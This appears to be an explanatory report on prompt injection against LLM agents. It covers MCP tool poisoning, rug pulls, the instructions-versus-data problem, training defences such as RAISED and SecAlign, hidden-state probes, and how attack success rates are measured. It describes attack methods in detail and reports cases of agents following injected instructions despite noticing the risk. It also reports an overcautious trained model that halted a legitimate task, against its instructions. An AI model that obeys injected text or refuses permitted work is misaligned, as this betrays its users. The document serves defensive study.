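The relationship between capability and risk no longer looks simple. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company invests in training models to resist attacks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also warn that their scenarios came from published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. An attacker who adapted to a particular model might succeed more often.

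The choice of test cases also matters a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9%, and among the most resistant here. The two teams may have used different versions, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

Newer models were still vulnerable to MCPTox attacks in April 2026. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five models without extra defences resisted 62.1% of these attacks on average, but at least 92.78% of the attacks in three collections of injections in web pages and other content. This fits Invariant's suspicion that tool descriptions influence models more than such content does, although the attacks also differed in wording and purpose.

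It's less clear how much the software around the model matters. In nine of Shaikh and Montaruli's 12 setups, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the setups deliberately checked tool descriptions. The framework Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, partly because it happens to reject duplicate tool names, which blocked 14 of the scenarios.

Huang and colleagues, who tested seven finished applications, concluded instead that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They tried four attacks on each application and judged that 16 of the 28 attempts failed, seven partly worked and five fully worked, four of them on Cursor. But Cursor ran with its default mix of models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of the attacks failed because the model refused. Applications differ in what they show users and which files they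 can open, but this test can't separate those effects from the model's.

### What each remedy stops

Invariant Labs, Microsoft and others recommend four measures aimed specifically at tools. Each works against some attacks and does nothing about others.

| Attack | Show the full definition | Allow only listed tools | Pin the definition by its hash | Review changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction present at approval, including one about another tool | Yes, if someone reads it and notices | Only if the tool isn't on the list | No | No |
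| Definition altered after approval | Only if the host shows it again | No, if the tool is already listed | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
| Instruction in an error message | No | Only if the tool isn't on the list | No | No |
| Malicious server code | No | Only if the tool isn't on the list | No | Only if the review includes the code |

Showing users the full definitions would have exposed the number-adding tool, whose description openly mentioned private files. But this works only if users read every definition, including the parameters, and understand what each tool could do. The display also has to be accurate, and *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that the text a user approves can differ from the text the model receives.

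Restricting an agent to an approved list of tools keeps out servers that nobody has vetted, such as Maya's currency converter. Microsoft's *MCP03* recommends this for any agent in real use. The protection depends entirely on the vetting, though, and in Microsoft's invoice scenario the malicious server was already on the list.

**Pinning** is the most direct defense against a rug pull. The host stores a hash of each approved definition, which is a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character of the text does. Each time the host fetches the definition again, it compares the hashes and blocks the tool if they don't match. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack. Given Kosman's results, the hash should cover the entire definition, not just the description.

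Pinning a server's version number gives weaker protection. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers and found seven whose answers changed over time, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Such changes can be innocent, since an online service can change what it returns without a new release, but a malicious change could go unnoticed in the same way. A hash of the tool's definition wouldn't reveal it either if the definition stayed the same. Pinning the exact package version does help with software that runs on the user's own machine. For example, someone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of the Postmark package would not have received the backdoor.

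Honest developers update their tools too, so changes to a tool's definition need review. A hash can show that a definition has changed, but not whether the change is safe. Microsoft advises companies to review a new description as strictly as a change to the agent's standing instructions. The reviewer has to compare it with the old text, which public catalogues may not have. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive server versions in an MCP registry and found that the registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so a company has to save its own copies. Nobody has yet measured how often it should check them, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026).

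Software can do part of the review. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions, or 7.2%. Six of the nine had a good reason to mention another tool. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a filter that checks every message, but a company connecting a hundred tools would have to look at only about seven of them. The scanner's bigger weakness is that it missed the other 25 scenarios. Some of these put the instruction in a tool's results, where a scan of descriptions can't find it.

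None of the four measures helps once an approved tool returns a malicious error message. Stopping this attack requires checking the tool's results or limiting what the agent can do after reading them.

Pinning and scanning need few resources, yet Shaikh and Montaruli found neither in any of the frameworks they examined. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP developer kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the frameworks, sees its job as passing descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that users should connect only to servers they trust, although deepset promised to explain the risk in its documentation. For now, Maya's company will probably have to build or buy its own check to find out when the currency converter's description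 changes.

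## Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Malicious emails and poisoned tool descriptions work because a model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers can now reliably prevent. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that there may never be a reliable fix for prompt injection in LLMs.

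### SQL injection and its cure

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose Maya's company has a web page where staff can look up a supplier's prices. A careless developer might build each command by pasting whatever the user types into a line of SQL. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a supplier's name, the database may run it, which can expose or change every record.

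A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the value separately:

```sql
-- the command
SELECT price FROM quotes WHERE supplier = ?

-- the value, sent separately
Harlow
```

The question mark fixes the value's role in advance, so the database only compares the value with the names in the `supplier` column. If someone types a command as the value, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

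A prompt for an LLM can look much the same:

```text
Summarise this email for Maya in two sentences.

<email>
{text of the email}
</email>
```

The harness inserts the email into the prompt before the model runs. The model then receives the request and the email as a single sequence of tokens and processes both in the same way. The tags around the email are also tokens, and they may influence the output, but nothing guarantees that the text between them won't act as an instruction.

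David C's argument runs as follows:

1. SQL injection happens when a database runs data as a command.
2. Databases handle commands and values differently. A parameterised query uses that difference to keep them apart, whatever the input.
3. An LLM has no such difference to use, because it only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to give it less weight all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
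4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Developers should make attacks rarer and less harmful, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for an LLM.

This is why he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whether whoever made each request has permission. Maya's assistant can't rely on that check because it can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out.

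The first two steps are uncontroversial. The third is correct about the mechanism, but the fourth doesn't follow from it alone. Next-token prediction has no built-in distinction between French and German either, yet models rarely confuse them. A model might likewise learn to tell instructions from data very well. Without a built-in boundary, nobody can guarantee the separation, but only experiments can show how often it fails. David C mostly allows for this, with phrases like "may never" and "a good chance", although he also writes once that the risk "can't be mitigated".

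Websites were slow to protect themselves against SQL injection even though a fix existed. The vulnerability became known in the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked around 2010 because few sites had dealt with the risk. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build LLMs into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

Separating instructions from data is also harder for an agent than for a SQL database because an agent often needs to act on instructions in the text it reads. A database never needs to run a supplier's name as a command, so it loses nothing by refusing to. But if Maya asks her assistant to complete the steps in a ticket from the IT department, the assistant has to follow instructions that someone else wrote.

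*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that tells the user to enter a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool results would be hard to hijack, but it couldn't get past that page.

So the model has to separate the instructions that Maya's request covers from those it doesn't. Suppose the ticket asks for a password reset, a software update and a list of staff phone numbers for a contractor. The third step might be legitimate, or a stranger might have added it. A careful employee would probably ask someone. A rule based on where the text came from can't settle this, because all three steps are in the same ticket.

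### Marking untrusted text

Developers can at least tell the model which text is untrusted. In 2024 Microsoft researchers proposed a group of methods for this, called spotlighting. The simplest puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, and the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between. Another, datamarking, repeats a special character throughout the text. A third encodes the text so it no longer looks like ordinary language, and relies on the model to decode it. Microsoft (2025) listed spotlighting among its defences.

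How much spotlighting helps depends on the model. Dhouib and colleagues retested it in 2026 on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections in the tool results. On Qwen3.8-27B, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 5.8% to 0.9% of attacked cases. The rate barely changed on Nemotron-3-Nano, from 11.7% to 11.4%, and rose on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 43.9%.

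In the same study, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered the attack success rate on all three models, though only from 39.5% to 34.1% on Gemma. It also cut Gemma's score on one attack-free test of tool use from 57% to 33%.

One reason for these mixed results may be that models give a text's label less weight than its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role, such as user or tool, a model internally assigns to a piece of text. When text in a tool's result sounded like a user's request, the model represented it much as it represents real requests, despite the "tool" label. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was stronger, and the researchers could measure the confusion before the model produced its first token.

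Better labels can't fully solve this problem. A harness can prevent text in an email from passing as a label, for instance by stripping out anything that imitates one. But it can't ensure that the model treats text according to its label, because the label's effect on the output comes from training.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also strengthen that effect through training. In instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, a model learns a ranking of sources. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then text from tools. When sources conflict in a training example, the correct output follows the higher-ranked one.

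A related method, SecAlign, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, which contains an injection. The training makes the answer that does the user's task more likely relative to the one that follows the injection.

Such training helps to a limited extent. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found improvements against "specific, constrained adversaries", but a broader group of people might email Maya. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that none of the models it tested was fully robust.

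Training against injections can also make a model worse at other work. Dhouib and colleagues trained Nemotron with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign. Increasing the training from 313 to 625 steps cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of short Python programs from 64.6% to 13.4%.

Researchers also found that defensive training can interfere with tasks that contain no attack. In one such task, the agent had to change a password. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and finished the job. A model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions told it to finish without help. The researchers think this happened because the training repeatedly steered the model away from injected instructions in tool results but gave it much less practice at following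 legitimate ones.

### RAISED

RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to avoid both costs. It starts from the observation that a model usually does the right thing when there is no injection, so training only has to preserve that behaviour when there is one. The training has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model writes a small simulated environment, with tools, a user's request and a program that checks the result. The researchers steer it towards tasks in which the agent has to act on guidance from a tool, such as a way to recover from a failed step.
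2. The frozen copy attempts the task. For the runs they keep, the researchers record the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens at each point.
3. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool results. It doesn't see the user's request, just as a real attacker often wouldn't.
4. A second copy, the student, processes the same runs, sometimes with the injections added. Training moves its next-token probabilities towards the recorded ones.

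For each run, the training minimises

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the recorded distribution over next tokens at position $i$, $h'_i$ is all the text before that position, with or without injections, and $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

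Suppose the frozen copy, given a clean inbox, assigns a 98% probability to Tom's address as the recipient. The student gets the same inbox plus the competitor's passage, and training moves it towards the same 98%. Both versions include Harlow's real email, so the student doesn't learn to ignore emails in general.

The table gives Gemma's results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which tool results can also contain instructions the agent should follow.

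| Defence on Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

The two methods stop about the same share of attacks but differ in how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete, especially on AgentDyn, where an agent that distrusts every tool result can't finish many of the tasks. The training objective seems to explain much of this difference. With identical training data, Gemma completed only 17.5% of AgentDyn's tasks after standard fine-tuning on example answers, compared with 55.5% after self-distillation, the probability-matching method that RAISED uses.

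RAISED also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo for the other two models, to 0.5% for Nemotron and 0.9% for Qwen. Spotlighting had already achieved 0.9% on Qwen without any training, so RAISED is most useful for models that start out weak against injection.

All of these attacks were static, meaning that nobody adjusted them to the model under test. The researchers did try PISmith, a tool that revises its attacks according to what works, but in most setups it never had a successful attack to learn from. They do not treat this as evidence that the model is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports their caution by showing that attacks adapted to 12 published defences defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

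### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker defence

Training on attacks from a tool like PISmith, a natural response if static attacks are too easy, works less well than the number of attacks might suggest. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on an experiment by researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden. They ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other tool, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

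The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen. Against the most effective attack, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

This compared two retrained models, so it doesn't show that retraining made the original model worse. Chance could account for a gap of eight tasks, although the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The collections differed in the tools they came from as well as in size.

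The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so a tool can pass them by making trivial changes to the text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore be versions of only a few tricks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same three universities, found direct signs of this in an earlier paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They added RL-Hammer's attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B and found that the attacks were concentrated in two patterns. The training cut the average success rate of unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

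Both projects respond by rewarding the attack tool for finding new techniques and by training the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. In He and colleagues' experiment, adding this reasoning step to the training examples reduced the 19.6% to 4.2%. The later project also tested its system, PIPETTE, against attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries. These attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, which the team had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them.

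Checking actions against the request has an advantage over looking for suspicious text, because an attacker can reword an email but can't change what Maya asked for. This works well for her price comparison, which doesn't call for emailing a stranger. The IT ticket is harder to check this way, because He and colleagues want each tool call to follow from the user's request alone, and "complete the steps in this ticket" gives the model very little to check a step against.

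### Signals of an injection inside the model

A model might also carry information about an injection without using it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

As a model processes its context, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state just before the model began its output and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

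$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $z$ is high when the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the model follows it.

Each probe was trained on eight combinations of tasks, attacks and standing instructions, then tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Given one case with an injection and one without, the probes scored the case with the injection higher between 93.4% and 97.9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes also worked on versions of two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

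This counts against the strongest reading of the NCSC argument. Nobody built a distinction between instructions and data into these models, but training produced internal signals that closely track when a third party's instruction appears in the input.

However, the signals don't reliably affect what the model does. In the hardest AgentDojo settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded 47.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 634 cases where a probe had detected an injection, and found two main kinds of failure. In some cases the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in others it did but the model went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 also mentioned the risk and went ahead in some of the tool-poisoning tests of July 2026.

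The researchers then had their software insert a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on GPT-oss-20B. Inserting the warning every time worked about as well against attacks, but the models completed fewer ordinary tasks.

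It's less clear what the probes detect. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with 128 possible explanations, and the general one, that a prompt injection risk was present, was never the best match. For two of the Qwen models, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which is also true of a legitimate IT ticket. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 96.5% on cases from two other benchmarks, most of them from AgentDyn, which mixes legitimate and malicious instructions. This is encouraging, but the score covers the whole set, so we can't tell from it how often the probe mistook legitimate instructions for attacks.

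The signal also remained strong when the researchers rewrote injections until they fooled the model. However, they acknowledge that neither of their adaptive tests optimised an attack against the probe, which a real attacker might do.

### Can a learned distinction become an enforced one?

A developer who uses a parameterised query correctly knows what will happen to every possible value. RAISED and the probes give no such guarantee. Their success rates describe only the attacks that researchers tried, and an attacker can choose a different one. Even a very low rate gives limited reassurance when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each of the competitor's emails had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 63%.

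Further training can lower that 1%, but it can't guarantee Maya's company that injections will fail, because the injected text still goes through the same network as everything else. RAISED roughly halved the largest change that injections caused in Gemma's hidden states, from 0.45 to 0.23 on a relative scale. Some change is unavoidable because the model has to process an email to use it, and nobody can yet inspect the remaining change and prove that it is harmless.

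Developers can get closer to a guarantee by giving up flexibility. In 2024, Piet and colleagues proposed using models that do one task and have never learned to follow instructions. Such a model might summarise Maya's email, but neither she nor a stranger could tell it to do anything else. David C prefers to accept that the model can be confused and have ordinary software limit what it can do after it has read a stranger's text.

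A learned distinction may still be good enough for some jobs. Companies already manage the risk that employees will occasionally fall for a fraudulent email. If the assistant only drafted replies for Maya to check, she could probably tolerate a rare failure. But it can send any contract to any address without asking her, so one failure is enough to leak the contract.

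## How the chance of a successful attack is measured

If each of the competitor's emails has a 1% chance of working, a hundred emails give him a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that every email has the same chance, whatever happened to the others. Laboratory tests show that this assumption is often wrong. They also show that the success rate depends heavily on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In one of Anthropic's tests, 9% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in 78% of the scenarios.

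Testers need a success rate because prompt injection is probabilistic. The same email could fail one day and work the next, a small change of wording can make a failed attack succeed, and the competitor can keep trying. A useful figure therefore gives the kind of attack, how often it succeeded and how many tries the attacker had, rather than just saying that an attack "works" on Maya's assistant.

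### Attempts and scenarios

Most tests consist of scenarios. A scenario usually includes a user's task, an attacker's goal, and a rule for deciding whether the attacker reached that goal (*AutoPI*, 2026). In Maya's case, the task is to compare Harlow's prices, the goal is to steal the contract, and the attack succeeds if the contract goes to an outside address. An attempt is one run of the agent with an injection in place.

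Suppose testers attack two assistants in four scenarios, making ten attempts per scenario against each assistant. Four of the forty attempts against each assistant succeed. All four successes against assistant A occur in the same scenario, while the attacks on assistant B succeed once in each scenario.

| | Attempts that succeeded | Average chance of success within 5 attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
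|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| Assistant B | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The first column is the success rate per attempt. The second is the success rate within *k* attempts, with *k* = 5. This is the chance that at least one of five attempts, picked at random from the ten at a scenario, succeeded. The third is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

All three are called the "attack success rate", so a headline figure could be any of them. The last two also tend to rise with the number of attempts, so quoting them without that number makes little sense.

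### The chance of at least one success

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 1,000, this gives $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The competitor would get one success on average, because the chance of getting two or more offsets the 37% chance of getting none. His chance of at least one success would be 1% with ten attempts, 9.5% with a hundred, and 95% with three thousand.

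These figures hold only for independent attempts with the same chance of success, and most tests don't look like that.

### When trying again adds nothing

A model might always fail in 1% of scenarios and never fail in the rest, which makes its average failure rate 1%. For a hundred attempts, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one successful attack. The true chance is still 1%, because the competitor's first email works if Maya's setup is one of the vulnerable ones, and all hundred fail if it isn't. Her company can't tell from the average which group it is in.

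Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence between attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. If 200 attempts were independent at that rate, at least one would be practically certain to succeed. The measured success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%, so all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios.

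The gap is smaller when attacks rarely succeed and the attacker has few tries. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time on the first attempt and 6.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The formula would give 8.6% for 15 attempts.

Both results could fall below the formula because scenarios differ in difficulty. Extra attempts help less in a scenario where the attacker was already likely to succeed, so when difficulty varies, the average chance of success is lower than the formula gives for the average $p$. This assumes the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who studies each failure and improves the next email can do better than the formula, because $p$ rises as the emails improve.

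### What zero successes can show

Suppose Maya's company sends its assistant 300 test injections and none works. That doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

A rate above 1% would make this result even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

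This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and repeating a scenario adds little information if it always gives the same result. In one browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always have the same result, the test amounts to 110 observations and the limit is about 2.7%.

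Either limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test attacks, so it can't cover a new kind of attack that the test didn't include.

### What counts as a success

The scoring rule can affect the measured attack success rate more than the choice of model does. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. Counting any use of the tool the attacker wanted gave an attack success rate of 21.7%. Also checking the call's arguments lowered it to 1.2%.

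Maya and the competitor both want the assistant to use `send_mail`, but she wants it to write to Tom and the competitor wants the message sent to himself. A scorer that checks only the tool's name would count Maya's ordinary message as a theft.

A program can check whether an attack succeeded when success leaves a clear trace, such as an email to a particular address. Some benchmarks also use a separate LLM to judge goals that a program can't easily check, such as whether a summary is misleading.

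Mistakes in the setup can be just as hard to spot. Gray Swan discovered that it had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered. A default setting had changed, and nobody noticed before Anthropic published the results.

### Claude Fable 5.1 by setting

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published with the model. Anthropic tested the model in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web.

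For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The tested model had reasoning turned on in every case.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards against injection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
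| Coding | 200 | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | On | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing | 10 | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards check tool results before the model acts on them. In browsing, Anthropic also used a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. The browsing rows without safeguards are for comparison only, because the product Anthropic tested always checks for injections.

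In coding, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios because it had 200 tries at each. In computer use, the safeguards had little to stop, since only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them.

The table also shows why the rate per attempt can't be used in the formula. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts should break every coding scenario, but nine of the 40 remained unbroken.

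The settings are hard to compare because the attacker had 20 times as many tries at each scenario in coding as in browsing, and the attacks came from different sources. Coding and computer use also rank in the opposite order on Gray Swan's separate benchmark, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use and 0.3% of the time in coding.

#### Which model answered

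Many of these results aren't really about Fable 5.1, because an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers when Anthropic's classifiers block a request. The classifiers look for dangerous requests involving cybersecurity or biology. The same switch happens for users, so testing the whole system makes sense, but Opus 4.8 wrote 95% of the valid responses in the coding test.

Attacks succeeded in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself and in 9.77% of those that an older model answered. In browsing, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a switch to an older model.

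Anthropic concludes that the switch almost entirely explains why Fable 5.1 did worse in coding than Claude Opus 5, which failed 2.68% of the time. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. A classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so the 369 are not a random sample and could have contained easier attacks.

Anthropic has released newer models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, the version in the table.

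### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It ran this version on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded with each model's reasoning turned on.

| Model | Older attacker, safeguards off | Stronger attacker, safeguards off | Stronger attacker, safeguards on |
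|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The models and scenarios were the same, so the rise from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 comes from the change of attacker. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. With safeguards on, the stronger attacker still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against each of the four models.

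Fable 5.1's classifiers again affected its result, though it is unclear whether they helped or hurt. They sent about 64% of its requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, which failed roughly nine times in ten. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

#### Why fixed tests understate the risk

A fixed test uses a set of attacks collected in advance. It's easy to run and repeat, so it's good for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse. But it measures resistance only to those attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to stick to them. *AutoPI* calls this robustness to a "frozen distribution".

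A fixed set of attacks also becomes a less useful test over time. Developers can train their models on similar attacks, and a model may then recognise the familiar patterns without handling new ones any better. An adaptive attacker looks for whatever this particular model still gets wrong. That's why a defence can stop nearly every attack in a public benchmark and then fail against most adaptive attacks, as most of the 12 defences did in the 2025 tests.

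Updating the set of attacks can also change the results. In July 2026, The Decoder gave Opus 5's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic put it at 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The new attacks probably explain much of the increase, although Anthropic had also changed the setup so that older models could answer some requests.

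Shade is also an imperfect stand-in for an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. Training on the scenarios gave it an advantage that an outside attacker wouldn't have, but an attacker who adjusted to the newer models might have succeeded more often. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

*AutoPI* recommends testing against an attacker with plenty of resources and stating the number of attempts behind each figure. It reports the share of scenarios broken after different numbers of attempts, so readers can see whether the attacker had stopped making progress or would probably have broken more scenarios with more attempts.

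### Comparing models from different companies

Gray Swan's benchmark is the most direct comparison of how safe different developers' models are. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers helped create it. Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on more than one model. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making unwanted payments.

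These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a 9.2% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

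Anthropic published these figures about its own products, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Some choices worked against Claude. Gray Swan tested it without its injection safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs on. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because people had written some of the attacks specifically for them. The gap between Claude and the other models is too large to dismiss easily, but the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

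Shade is less suitable for comparing different companies' models. Gray Swan used it on another developer's model, Beam, by replaying 85 realistic agent runs from the point where an injection could appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing the result with other models' results, because Shade had trained against Claude. Its attacks may work better on Claude for that reason. Replaying one model's run on another can also produce odd behaviour unrelated to the attack.

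#### OpenAI and Google

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's most recent figures. The company reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. This fits the general pattern that injections in text from tools are harder to resist than those in text from a user.

If 2.87% is the failure rate per attempt, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts. More attempts would hardly help if the failures were all in a few scenarios. A single score isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The score also isn't comparable with Claude's 1.0% within 15 attempts, which was measured on a different set of attacks.

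The newest evidence on Google's models comes from *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor that uses long business tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has recorded one. The company has an obvious interest in finding flaws that others miss, but if it is right, Carbon's perfect scores elsewhere reflected the limits of those tests.

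#### Independent comparisons

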